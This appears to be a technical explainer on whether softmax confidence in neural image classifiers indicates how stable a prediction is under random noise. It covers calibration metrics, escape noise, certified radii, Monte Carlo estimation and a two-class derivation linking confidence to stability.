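# Softmax confidence and prediction stability under noise in neural classifiers

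## Softmax confidence and the question of whether it shows stability

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Given a photograph of a cat, such a network might output "cat" with a softmax confidence of 0.84, on a scale from 0 to 1. This number measures how strongly the network favours "cat" over the other classes. It is an empirical question whether the number also indicates how much random noise someone could add to the photograph before the output changed to "dog". Researchers have studied this question in several ways that do not measure the same thing.

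The stability of a prediction is the probability that the predicted class stays the same under noise of a stated kind and size. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means that each pixel's value in each colour channel is shifted by an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the size of the noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of size 0.1 typically shifts each value by roughly a tenth of the full range. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023) call stability "average-case robustness" in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*. Other papers report the flip rate, which is one minus stability, or the escape noise, which is the smallest noise size at which the original class is predicted in no more than half of the noisy trials.

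Softmax confidence takes much less computation than a test of stability. The network produces it along with the prediction in one forward pass, meaning one run of the image through the network. Stability has to be estimated by adding noise and running the network repeatedly, because nobody can compute a neural network's noise probabilities exactly, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) uses a light test with seven passes per image, one for the clean image and six for altered copies. *APEX* (Ren, Luo and Li, 2026), which adds noise to the hidden layers instead of the pixels, uses 1,000 on most datasets. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 noisy copies per image before their estimates settled. On a test set of 10,000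 images, that makes 100 million passes, almost all of which would be unnecessary if confidence, which needs only 10,000, could stand in for the noise test.

### From logits to confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and the class with the largest logit is the prediction. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

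$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1}+\dots+e^{z_K}}$$

If a classifier gives the classes cat, dog and toad logits of 4, 2 and 1, the exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives softmax probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Confidence is the largest of these, 0.84. Researchers often call it the maximum softmax probability, or MSP. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline score for detecting a network's mistakes in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

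Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits. Dividing the softmax numerator and denominator by the largest exponential gives a confidence of $1/(1+e^{-2}+e^{-3})$ for "cat", where 2 and 3 are its leads over "dog" and "toad". The logit margin is the smaller of these leads, here 2. Margin and confidence usually move together, but with more than two classes, confidence can change while the margin stays the same. If the toad's logit rises from 1 to 2, the margin is still 2, but confidence falls from 0.84 to 0.79.

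Confidence also depends on the overall scale of the logits. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) analyses temperature scaling, which multiplies every logit by the same positive number. This sharpens or flattens the probabilities but keeps the classes in the same order, so the prediction doesn't change. Doubling the cat's logits to 8, 4 and 2 raises its confidence to 0.98, while halving them lowers it to 0.63. Predictions for noisy copies of the image don't change either, so the network with doubled logits has exactly the same stability at every noise size but higher confidence. A confidence of 0.98 therefore cannot correspond to the same stability under noise in every network.

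Noise changes a prediction when it carries the image across a decision boundary, the set of inputs where the two largest logits tie and a different class wins on either side. Cohen and colleagues draw this as a map of coloured regions, one colour per predicted class, with a round Gaussian cloud centred on the image. Stability is the share of the cloud that lies in regions of the image's own colour. The margin and confidence need not track stability, even though the margin is zero on the boundary and positive away from it. This is because the margin is in units of logits and the noise is in units of pixels. If the logits change steeply between nearby images, faint noise can erase a margin of 2, but if they are nearly flat, even heavy noise may not.

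### Confidence, stability, correctness and calibration

Discussions of confidence and stability often bring in two other properties, correctness and calibration. A prediction is correct if it matches the true label, while confidence and stability are both measured without that label. Kalita and Singh distinguish accuracy, which measures agreement with the label, from a consistency score, which measures the model's agreement with itself. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct predictions, so it describes a set of predictions rather than any single one. In an example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a calibrated network that makes 100 predictions at confidence 0.8 should get 80 of them right.

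Softmax confidence does not determine whether a prediction is stable under noise, and neither property guarantees that the prediction is correct. A network may classify a cat photograph correctly with confidence 0.97, yet label half its slightly noisy copies "dog" because the image lies near a decision boundary where confidence changes steeply. It may give the correct class only 0.40 for a murky picture of a deer, with the remaining 0.60 spread thinly over nine other classes, and still predict "deer" under any moderate amount of noise. It may also label a white ship against a blue sky "airplane" on the clean image and every noisy copy, so that the prediction is stable but wrong. Even a well-calibrated network may make this mistake with confidence 0.95, since about five in every hundred predictions at that confidence should be wrong.

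*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes a model that outputs "cat" with confidence 0.7 for each of ten images, seven of which show cats. The model is perfectly calibrated. If it ignores its input, it is also perfectly stable, because noise can't change its output. Yet it is wrong on three images, and its confidence can't be used to identify them because it is the same for all ten.

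### Calibration error and AUROC

The usual number for miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ predictions by confidence into $M$ bins, usually of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with the average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of 0. Pavlovic works through nine predictions in five bins, of which the lowest two are empty:

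| Bin | Confidence of correct predictions | Confidence of wrong predictions | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.500 | 0.545 | 0.045 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.64, 0.70, 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.063 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.83, 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.667 | 0.867 | 0.200 |

Weighting the gaps by 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9 gives an ECE of 0.104. Average confidence over all nine predictions is 0.716 and accuracy is 0.667, so the model is somewhat overconfident, which ordinary training can cause.

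ECE depends on the bins. Splitting the same nine predictions into ten bins instead of five raises it to 0.176, so ECE values from papers that use different bins are only loosely comparable. Kalita and Singh use 15 equal-width bins. ECE can also miss errors inside a bin, a weakness that *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes for binned measures in general. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) rewrites the formula in a way that shows why. Each bin contributes the absolute value of the average of correctness (1 or 0) minus confidence, so positive and negative differences can cancel. If half the images in a bin have confidence 0.62 and are right 78% of the time, and the other half have confidence 0.78 and are right 62% of the time, the bin contributes nothing.

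A badly calibrated score can still be useful for sorting. The standard measure of how well it sorts is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. Hendrycks and Gimpel give a simpler interpretation of the area as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. In Pavlovic's example, treating the six correct predictions as positives and the three wrong ones as negatives gives 18 pairs. The correct prediction has the higher confidence in 11 of them, so the AUROC is 11/18, or 0.61. Most of the other seven pairs involve the wrong prediction at 0.92, which has a higher confidence than any correct prediction.

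Squaring all nine confidence scores preserves their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.61, but the five-bin ECE rises from 0.104 to 0.326. Calibration and ranking are separate properties, and Cattelan and Silva (2023) warn in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that tuning a model for calibration may even make its confidence scores worse at separating errors from correct predictions. They also note that AUROC does not reflect the classifier's accuracy, so a network with 5% errors and one with 40% can have the same value.

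To test whether softmax confidence indicates stability, one can compute an AUROC that counts an image as positive if its predicted class stayed the same under noise, whether or not that class was correct. Other AUROCs for confidence count correct predictions as positives, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Three comparisons

Papers that relate confidence to stability compare different things, and the difference lies mainly in what counts as one data point.

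In the comparison over training, each data point is a checkpoint, a copy of the network saved during training. Researchers can average confidence and stability over the same set of images at each checkpoint and see whether the two averages move together. Ren and colleagues do this with escape noise, using a ResNet-18 and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. ResNet-18 is a widely used 18-layer image network with shortcut connections that let signals skip some layers. A run of 100 epochs, or full passes through the training images, yields 100 data points if one checkpoint is saved per epoch, however many images go into each average.

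The comparison across images uses a trained network with fixed weights and pairs each image's confidence with its stability. Han and colleagues ask whether softmax is a "good enough" estimator of the probability that a prediction survives noise. In a weak form, this means only that images with higher confidence tend to be more stable. In a strong form, it means that confidence equals stability, so a prediction at 0.84 keeps its class in 84% of noisy trials. The strong form cannot hold at every noise size, because stability generally changes with σ and the confidence of the clean image does not.

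Comparing confidence and stability with correctness requires labels. One can then test how well each separates right predictions from wrong ones. One can also test, as Kalita and Singh do, whether stability adds anything once the confidence is known.

A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. The table below gives made-up values for two images, A and B, in two networks, each at an early and a late checkpoint.

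| | Early confidence | Early stability | Late confidence | Late stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1, image A | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Network 1, image B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Network 2, image A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Network 2, image B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

In Network 1, average confidence rises from 0.55 to 0.85 between the two checkpoints, while average stability stays at 0.70. At each checkpoint, the more confident image is also the more stable one, so a user could identify the less stable prediction from confidence alone. Comparing only the averages would miss this relationship. Growth in the scale of the logits can produce this pattern because it raises confidence without changing stability. Network 2 shows the opposite pattern, in which both averages rise but the more confident image at each checkpoint is the less stable one.

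Testing how well confidence and stability each predict correctness also doesn't show whether they agree with each other. They could rank a set of images identically and both put the ship labelled "airplane" at the top. Or both could be excellent at finding errors and still be nearly unrelated on most images. In a network that is right 95% of the time, both scores might rank the wrong 5% lowest but order the other 95% in unrelated ways. Neither score's success at finding errors would then show which of the correct predictions would survive a noisy camera.

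## Measuring the stability of a prediction under noise

A prediction may be stable under one camera's noise but not another's, so a stability figure means little unless the reader knows where the noise enters the network, how it is distributed and how large it is.

### Flip rate, stability and escape noise

Write $\hat y(x)$ for the class that a network predicts for an image $x$. If $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ on every pixel value, the stability and the flip rate of the prediction are

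$$S_\sigma(x)=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(x+\varepsilon)=\hat y(x)\bigr],\qquad F_\sigma(x)=1-S_\sigma(x)$$

Alfadly, Bibi and Ghanem (2019) gave this formula for stability under additive noise of any distribution in *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks*. A network that gives the same output for every input gets a perfect score, so they compared only networks with similar accuracy on clean images.

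Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem in another way in *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random noise. They count how often the noisy prediction matches the true label, averaging only over images that the network classifies correctly without noise. They don't consider keeping a wrong answer a meaningful kind of robustness. This rule is sensible for ranking training methods but less useful for a comparison with softmax confidence, because a network also assigns confidence to its wrong predictions, and excluding them removes many low-confidence images.

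Escape noise turns the measurement around. It fixes the probability at one half and asks for the noise:

$$\sigma_{\text{esc}}(x)=\min\{\sigma>0:\;S_\sigma(x)\le 0.5\}$$

Ren and colleagues introduced this measure for noise in the hidden layers. They illustrate the underlying behaviour with two CIFAR-10 pictures of horses, one typical and one unusual. The network still classified the typical horse as "horse" in most trials at a noise size of 0.2, but its predictions for the unusual one began shifting to "bird" or "airplane" at smaller noise sizes.

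Escape noise and stability at a single noise size can rank two images differently. Suppose image A has a stability of 0.99 at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 at σ = 0.08, while image B has a stability of 0.95 at σ = 0.05 and 0.5 at σ = 0.20. A is more stable at σ = 0.05, but B has the larger escape noise. This can happen if B is close to one decision boundary and far from the others, while A is at a moderate distance from several.

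Averaging over a test set also loses information. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report an average stability of 97.64% among correct predictions when each pixel value shifts by a uniform random amount of up to 0.03. Only 89.82% of those images kept their class in at least 99% of the noisy copies. The average does not show that about one in ten fell below that threshold.

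### Adversarial distance, certified radius and changes during training

An adversarial perturbation is a change found by searching for one that makes the network err. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) distinguishes three questions about such changes: whether one exists within a given distance of the image, how far away the nearest one is, and which one within the given distance does the most damage. Stability instead measures how often a randomly drawn change alters the prediction.

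A prediction can be stable under random noise and still change under a small adversarial perturbation, because random noise rarely points in the harmful direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values, so Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.5. Its component along any one fixed direction is typically only about 0.1. If the only decision boundary is flat and 0.3 away from the image, an attacker needs a change of just over 0.3, while the random noise, though far longer, crosses the boundary in roughly one trial in 700. The ResNet-18 with an average stability of 97.64% had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard collection of adversarial attacks.

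A certified radius is harder to tell from stability, because its computation also uses random noise. Cohen and colleagues construct a new, smoothed classifier that outputs whichever class the original network predicts most often under Gaussian noise. If $p_A$ is the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up, no perturbation shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\bigr)$$

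can change the smoothed classifier's output, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. As *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) describes, the usual practice is to estimate a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ from samples and to certify the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ with that bound in place of $p_A$. With σ = 0.25 and a bound of 0.9, this gives 0.32. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier only, and the original network may still have an adversarial perturbation of length 0.05. The simplified radius shrinks to zero as $p_A$ falls to 0.5, which is also the threshold in the definition of escape noise.

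Predictions can also change during training, when the weights change but the image does not. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) record which saved checkpoints disagree with the final network's prediction for each test image, and they reject images whose predictions still disagreed late in training. The finished network's prediction for a photograph may be very stable under noise even if it changed from "dog" to "cat" after epoch 90. A photograph classified as "cat" throughout training may also be close to a decision boundary, even though its prediction never changed.

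### Noise in the pixels, the hidden layers or the weights

Ren and colleagues compare three places to add Gaussian noise to a trained network. Input noise changes the pixels. Activation noise leaves the image alone and changes the outputs of the hidden layers:

$$\tilde a_\ell=\phi(z_\ell)+\sigma\,\xi_\ell$$

Here $z_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ computes before its activation function $\phi$, and $\xi_\ell$ is a standard Gaussian vector, with a new draw for each layer and trial. Weight noise adds a random number to every parameter of the network. Ren and colleagues object to weight noise as a probe because it changes the model being studied.

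The same σ is not directly comparable across sites, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 while activations and weights have no fixed range. In one of their comparisons, Ren and colleagues used weight noise a tenth as large as the noise at the other two sites. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) measured weight noise relative to the standard deviation of the weights and found that accuracy fell to near-random levels once the noise clearly exceeded it.

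Activation noise has a related weakness. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a plain ReLU network, one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the output for any image, so confidence and stability under input noise stay the same. But the layer's activations are ten times larger, so activation noise of a fixed σ has a tenth of its former effect there. A difference in escape noise between two networks may therefore reflect only the scale of their activations.

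The shape of activation noise matters too. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) compares noise that is independent and equally strong in every unit with noise that follows the covariance of the activation changes caused by modified inputs. It keeps the average variance per unit the same for both, so that changing the shape of the noise doesn't also change its size.

Ren and colleagues argue that input noise is a constrained special case of activation noise. If one adds $\varepsilon$ to the image, the activations at layer $\ell$ change by

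$$\Delta_\ell(x,\varepsilon)=a_\ell(x+\varepsilon)-a_\ell(x)\approx J_\ell(x)\,\varepsilon$$

where $J_\ell(x)$ is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. The rest of the network then runs as usual. So every input perturbation has the same effect as some perturbation of the activations, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a layer has 10,000 units and the image has 3,072 pixel values, small input changes can move the activations in at most 3,072 independent directions. Activation noise moves them in all 10,000. It can even produce states that no image could, since noise added after a ReLU makes some outputs negative.

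This argument concerns which perturbations are possible, and it does not imply that stability under one kind of noise predicts stability under the other. Two experiments by Ren and colleagues suggest that it often doesn't. They trained networks on data with increasing shares of random labels. As that share rose, average escape noise fell steadily for activation noise but showed no consistent trend for input noise or weight noise.

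In the other experiment, Ren and colleagues removed all the images of one class and gave its label to a random half of another class's images, so that the two labels described the same kind of picture. Increasing activation noise shifted predictions steadily towards the reassigned label, but increasing input or weight noise did not. They take this as a reason to prefer activation noise for studying what a network has learned. Someone worried about a noisy camera would instead prefer input noise, because the camera's noise enters through the pixels. Under both input and activation noise, however, predictions were more stable for images that established scores rate as regular examples of their class.

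### What happens as activation noise grows

Ren and colleagues also prove a theorem about activation noise in ReLU networks. For images whose size stays below some bound, it splits the noisy activations at each layer into two parts:

$$\tilde a_\ell=\sigma v_\ell+r_\ell$$

The vector $v_\ell$ depends on the weights and the random draw but not on the image. The remainder $r_\ell$ depends on the image, but its size never exceeds a fixed limit, however large σ becomes.

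The proof goes layer by layer. After the first layer, $v_1$ is simply the noise $\xi_1$ and $r_1$ is the ordinary activation. To pass through the next layer, the proof uses two properties of ReLU. Multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, and changing its input by some vector changes its output by no more than the length of that vector. The first property lets σ come out in front, which gives

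$$v_\ell=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_\ell v_{\ell-1})+\xi_\ell$$

The second ensures that the remainder is no longer than the vector $W_\ell r_{\ell-1}+b_\ell$, where $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the layer's weights and biases. The length of this vector has a bound that doesn't depend on σ, so the same argument applies at every layer.

The logits are $\sigma U v_L+e$, where $v_L$ comes from the last hidden layer, $U$ contains the output layer's weights and no entry of $e$ exceeds some constant $C$ in absolute value. Dividing all logits by σ doesn't change which is largest, and the image-dependent part $e/\sigma$ shrinks towards zero as σ grows. For a given noise draw, let δ be the gap between the two largest entries of $U v_L$. Once σ exceeds $2C/\delta$, the network predicts the same class for every image under that draw. With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, this threshold is 40. Another draw may favour a different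 class, so over many trials the predictions settle into a fixed distribution that depends on the network but not on the image.

Ren and colleagues call this the large-noise regime. In the small-noise regime, the image-dependent part dominates and the network behaves much as it does without noise. The theorem does not give the noise level at which the transition occurs, because the constant $C$ involves the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices, which can be enormous in a deep network, and δ can be arbitrarily small for an unlucky draw. The empirical evidence is more useful. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the output distributions of different images became almost identical as noise increased, whether the noise was added to the pixels, the activations or the weights.

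The limit distribution also determines whether an image must escape. If heavy noise produces "frog" in 10% of trials, the stability of any "frog" prediction eventually falls towards 0.1 and must cross 0.5 on the way. If the figure is 70%, the prediction may never escape. Ren and colleagues found that under activation noise, the limit for ordinary networks was spread over many classes. Under input noise, it tended to concentrate on one class, so images of that class may have no escape noise. They also tested backdoored networks, which an attacker has trained to output a chosen class whenever a hidden trigger appears in the image. Under heavy activation noise, most of these networks predicted the attacker's class in the vast majority of trials.

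### Estimating stability by repeated trials

The standard procedure is Monte Carlo estimation, which means replacing a probability with a frequency in random trials:

1. Run the clean image through the network and record the predicted class.
2. Choose a grid of noise sizes. Alfadly and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.5.
3. At each noise size, draw fresh noise, run the network and record the class with the largest logit. Do this $T$ times.
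4. Divide the number of trials that kept the clean class by $T$ to estimate the stability.
5. For escape noise, go up the grid to the first noise size at which the estimate is 0.5 or less.

The standard error of a stability S estimated from T trials is $\sqrt{S(1-S)/T}$, which is largest at S = 0.5. At that value, it is about 0.016 with the 1,000 trials that Ren and colleagues used on most datasets, 0.05 with the 100 they used on the much larger ImageNet, and 0.005 with the roughly 10,000 per image that Han and colleagues needed. Fifty images took Han and colleagues an hour and 41 minutes on a CPU and 20 minutes on a GPU. A formula that approximates the network as linear near each image took 8 seconds on the CPU and 2 seconds on the GPU, but it becomes less accurate as the noise grows.

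A sampling error in stability shifts the escape noise more when stability falls slowly as σ increases. If stability drops from 0.55 to 0.45 between σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.12, an error of 0.016 in stability shifts the escape noise by about 0.003. If stability drops from 0.52 to 0.48 between σ = 0.10 and σ = 0.20, the same error shifts it by 0.04.

Taking the first crossing also biases the result downwards. Suppose the true stability is 0.51 at ten neighbouring grid points. With 1,000 independent trials at each, the chance that at least one estimate is 0.5 or below is about 96%, so the procedure will almost certainly produce a false escape. A finer grid makes this worse. Scaling the same random draws to each noise size removes much of the jitter between neighbouring points.

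The flip rate of very stable predictions is also hard to measure. Even if none of 1,000 trials changes the class, the rate could still be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence. Zhao lists several methods for rarer flips, including adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a sequence of more likely ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million can be split into six successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten and needing only a modest number of samples.

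Alfadly and colleagues also use a stricter score, which counts an image as robust only if the predicted class stays the same for all $m$ noisy copies. Unlike stability, this score depends on the number of copies. A prediction with a stability of 0.99 passes 90% of the time with 10 copies but only 37% of the time with 100.

**Clipping.** Noise can push pixel values below 0 or above 1, so Ren and colleagues clip them to that range, which changes the noise. On a black pixel, half of the draws have no effect and the other half brighten it, which raises its average value by 0.4σ. A dark background therefore becomes greyer as well as noisier. If σ is very large, clipping turns nearly every pixel value into 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of its original value.

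Some images never escape within the noise grid. Their predictions are still above 0.5 at the largest noise size, so their escape noise is undefined. Suppose three images escape at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and a fourth does not escape. The average escape noise is 0.2 if the fourth image is dropped, 0.275 if it is recorded at a grid maximum of 0.5, and 0.4 if it is recorded at a grid maximum of 1.0. The median is 0.25 with either grid maximum. A reported average is hard to interpret without the share of images that never escaped.

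### Two classes and three classes

Even for a linear classifier, escape noise can be infinite. Take two classes separated by a flat boundary at a distance $r$ from the image. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, and it is as likely to point away from the boundary as towards it. The probability that the prediction changes is therefore below 0.5 at any noise size, and stability approaches 0.5 as σ grows but never reaches it. Sampling error can still produce an apparent escape in a finite experiment. At σ = 20r the true stability is 0.52, but an estimate from 1,000 trials has about a one in nine chance of being 0.5 or less.

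Now add a third class, arranged so that the three classes divide the plane into equal wedges of 120 degrees, and place the image at distance $r$ from both edges of its own wedge. The prediction survives only if the noise crosses neither edge. The noise components towards the two edges have a correlation of 0.5, and Han and colleagues' formula for linear classifiers gives the stability as

$$S_\sigma=\Pr\left[Z_1<\frac{r}{\sigma},\;Z_2<\frac{r}{\sigma}\right]$$

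where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are standard normal variables with that correlation. Very heavy noise makes all three wedges equally likely, so stability falls towards 1/3. It passes 0.5 when $r/\sigma$ is about 0.39, which means that escape noise is about 2.5 times the distance.

| Noise size σ | Stability, two classes | Stability, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5r | 0.977 | 0.959 |
| r | 0.841 | 0.745 |
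| 2r | 0.691 | 0.546 |
| 2.54r | 0.653 | 0.500 |
| 10r | 0.540 | 0.374 |
| no limit | 0.500 | 0.333 |

The smallest adversarial perturbation is $r$ in both cases, and the two stabilities are close under faint noise, but escape noise is infinite in one case and finite in the other. Escape noise also depends on the angle between the boundaries. If the two edges of the image's region met at a right angle, it would be about $1.8r$. Because escape noise depends on more than the distance to the nearest boundary, comparing it between tasks with different numbers of classes requires care.

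### How much the choice of perturbation matters

Kalita and Singh compared the effects of six mild image changes. They used four convolutional networks with fixed ImageNet weights and trained only a new output layer for each dataset. Gaussian noise had σ = 0.01, about a hundredth of the pixel range, and JPEG compression used quality 75. The table gives the average distance between clean and altered images, measured at the network's input after enlargement to 224 × 224 pixels, and the share of predictions that changed. OCTMNIST is a set of small retinal scans in four classes.

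| Change | CIFAR-10 distance | CIFAR-10 flip rate | OCTMNIST distance | OCTMNIST flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 2° | 15.2 | 9.8% | 0.0 | 0.0% |
| Brightness × 1.1 | 19.1 | 2.8% | 8.3 | 3.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 2.6 | 6.1% | 2.6 | 21.9% |
| Contrast × 1.1 | 7.6 | 2.5% | 5.4 | 3.6% |
| Blur | 5.5 | 9.1% | 6.1 | 14.9% |
| JPEG compression | 9.3 | 21.7% | 0.6 | 2.3% |

The same Gaussian noise changed 6.1% of predictions on CIFAR-10, 2% or less on each of two other sets of natural images, and 21.9% on OCTMNIST. The distance between the clean and altered images does not explain the differences. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as the brightness change did, yet it changed almost eight times as many predictions.

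The rotation had no effect on OCTMNIST because the scans are only 28 pixels wide. A 2-degree rotation moves even the outermost pixels by less than half a pixel along either axis, so rounding to the nearest pixel returns each one to its original position. If Kalita and Singh had not checked the distances, this could have looked like perfect stability under rotation.

Combining several changes into one score can hide such differences. Kalita and Singh's label stability is the share of the six altered copies that keep the clean prediction. Averaging the flip rates in the table gives 8.7% for CIFAR-10 and 7.7% for OCTMNIST, so the retinal predictions are slightly more stable by this measure, although Gaussian noise flips them more than three times as often. The ranking of networks also depends on which changes are included. Kalita and Singh rank theirs by a consistency score that combines label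 stability with the change in confidence. The rank correlation between the ranking based on all six changes and the ranking based on a single change averaged only 0.44, where 1 means the same order.

The shape of a random pixel noise distribution may matter less than its spread. Zhang and colleagues tested their standard ResNet-18 with uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise; Laplace noise produces more extreme values than the other two. At a nominal size of 0.1, the network kept 61.7%, 44.2% and 43.2% of its correct predictions, respectively. But uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 has a standard deviation of only 0.058, and Gaussian noise at a nominal size of 0.08 gave almost the same result, 61.9%. This is consistent with Han and colleagues' finding that many kinds of independent pixel noise act like Gaussian noise when an image has many pixels, because their combined effect on a linear decision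 boundary is nearly normally distributed. The argument does not extend to blur or compression, which change neighbouring pixels together.

The noise a network will encounter in use is often unknown. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore proposes searching a set of admissible noise distributions for the one that makes stability lowest, and reporting the stability under that distribution. This deliberately pessimistic estimate still describes random noise, unlike an adversarial distance, but it does not rely on a single distribution chosen in advance.

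## How confidence and stability are related mathematically

For a classifier with two classes and a flat decision boundary, softmax confidence and stability under Gaussian noise both have exact formulas that contain the logit margin. Eliminating the margin gives an equation relating confidence to stability. That equation also includes how steeply the margin changes as the pixels change, and this steepness causes most disagreements between confidence and stability.

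### Two classes and a flat boundary

Suppose the classes are cat and dog and the network predicts "cat". Write $g$ for the margin, the cat's logit minus the dog's. With two classes, the softmax formula for confidence reduces to

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

This is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 at a margin of zero towards 1.

Stability depends on what noise does to the margin. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the margin is too. Its gradient $\nabla g$ is the vector of its derivatives with respect to the pixel values. Noise $\varepsilon$ changes the margin by $\nabla g\cdot\varepsilon$, a weighted sum of independent normal draws. That sum is itself normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert$, where $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ is the length, or norm, of the gradient. The prediction survives if the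 margin stays positive, so

$$S_\sigma=\Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The margin-to-gradient ratio $g/\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ is the distance from the image to the boundary, because moving straight towards the boundary lowers the margin by $\lVert\nabla g\rVert$ for each unit of distance. Stability therefore depends only on how many noise sizes σ fit into that distance.

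Solving this equation for the margin gives $g=\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(S_\sigma)$. Substituting that into the formula for confidence gives

$$c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert\,\Phi^{-1}(S_\sigma)}}$$

Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, derive this relation for two-class neural networks. They split the network into an encoder, which turns the image into a vector of features, and a final linear layer with a weight vector $\mathbf w$ that separates the classes. Their formula contains $\lVert\mathcal J_h\mathbf w\rVert$, where $\mathcal J_h$ is the encoder's matrix of derivatives. This norm is the norm of the margin's gradient, by the chain rule. For a neural network the relation is only approximate, because it treats the encoder as linear over the range of the noise.

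In the exponent, $\Phi^{-1}(S_\sigma)$ converts stability into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for a stability of 0.5, 1 for 0.841 and 2 for 0.977. Multiplying by σ converts this into a distance in pixel units, and multiplying by the gradient norm converts the distance into logits. The sigmoid then converts the logits into a probability. Converting stability into confidence, or the reverse, therefore requires the gradient norm, which can't be determined from either number alone.

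The following values are for noise of size σ = 0.25.

| Case | Margin | Gradient norm | Distance to boundary | Confidence | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.977 |
| All logits tripled | 6 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.977 |
| Steeper margin | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | 0.881 | 0.691 |

Tripling the logits triples both the margin and its gradient. Their ratio stays the same, so rescaling the logits changes confidence but not stability under input noise. In the third case, the margin and confidence are the same as at the starting point, but the gradient is four times as steep, so the boundary is four times closer and the flip rate is 31% instead of 2%.

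Unequal gradients can also make confidence and stability rank two images in opposite orders. An image with a margin of 3 and a gradient norm of 16 has a confidence of 0.953 and a stability of 0.773, so it has higher confidence but lower stability than the image in the first row. This cannot happen in a two-class linear classifier, where the gradient is the same everywhere, but it can in a neural network, where the gradient generally differs between images.

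### The noise size at which the two numbers agree

Multiplying the sigmoid's input by 1.7 brings the curve within about 0.01 of Φ everywhere. Confidence and stability are therefore nearly equal when $\sigma\lVert\nabla g\rVert=1.7$. Stability is higher than confidence when there is less noise than this, and lower when there is more.

For the three cases in the table, stability matches confidence at noise sizes of about 0.43, 0.14 and 0.11. So in the two-class linear case, a confidence of 0.881 corresponds to a stability of about 0.88 at some noise size, but that size depends on the gradient norm, and rescaling the logits changes it.

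If the noise were added to the logits instead of the pixels, stability would not depend on the gradient. Confidence and stability are exactly equal when the noise added to each logit is an independent draw from the standard Gumbel distribution, because the probability that a given class has the largest total is then its softmax probability. This holds for any number of classes. With two classes, it follows from the difference between two independent Gumbel draws having the sigmoid as its distribution function.

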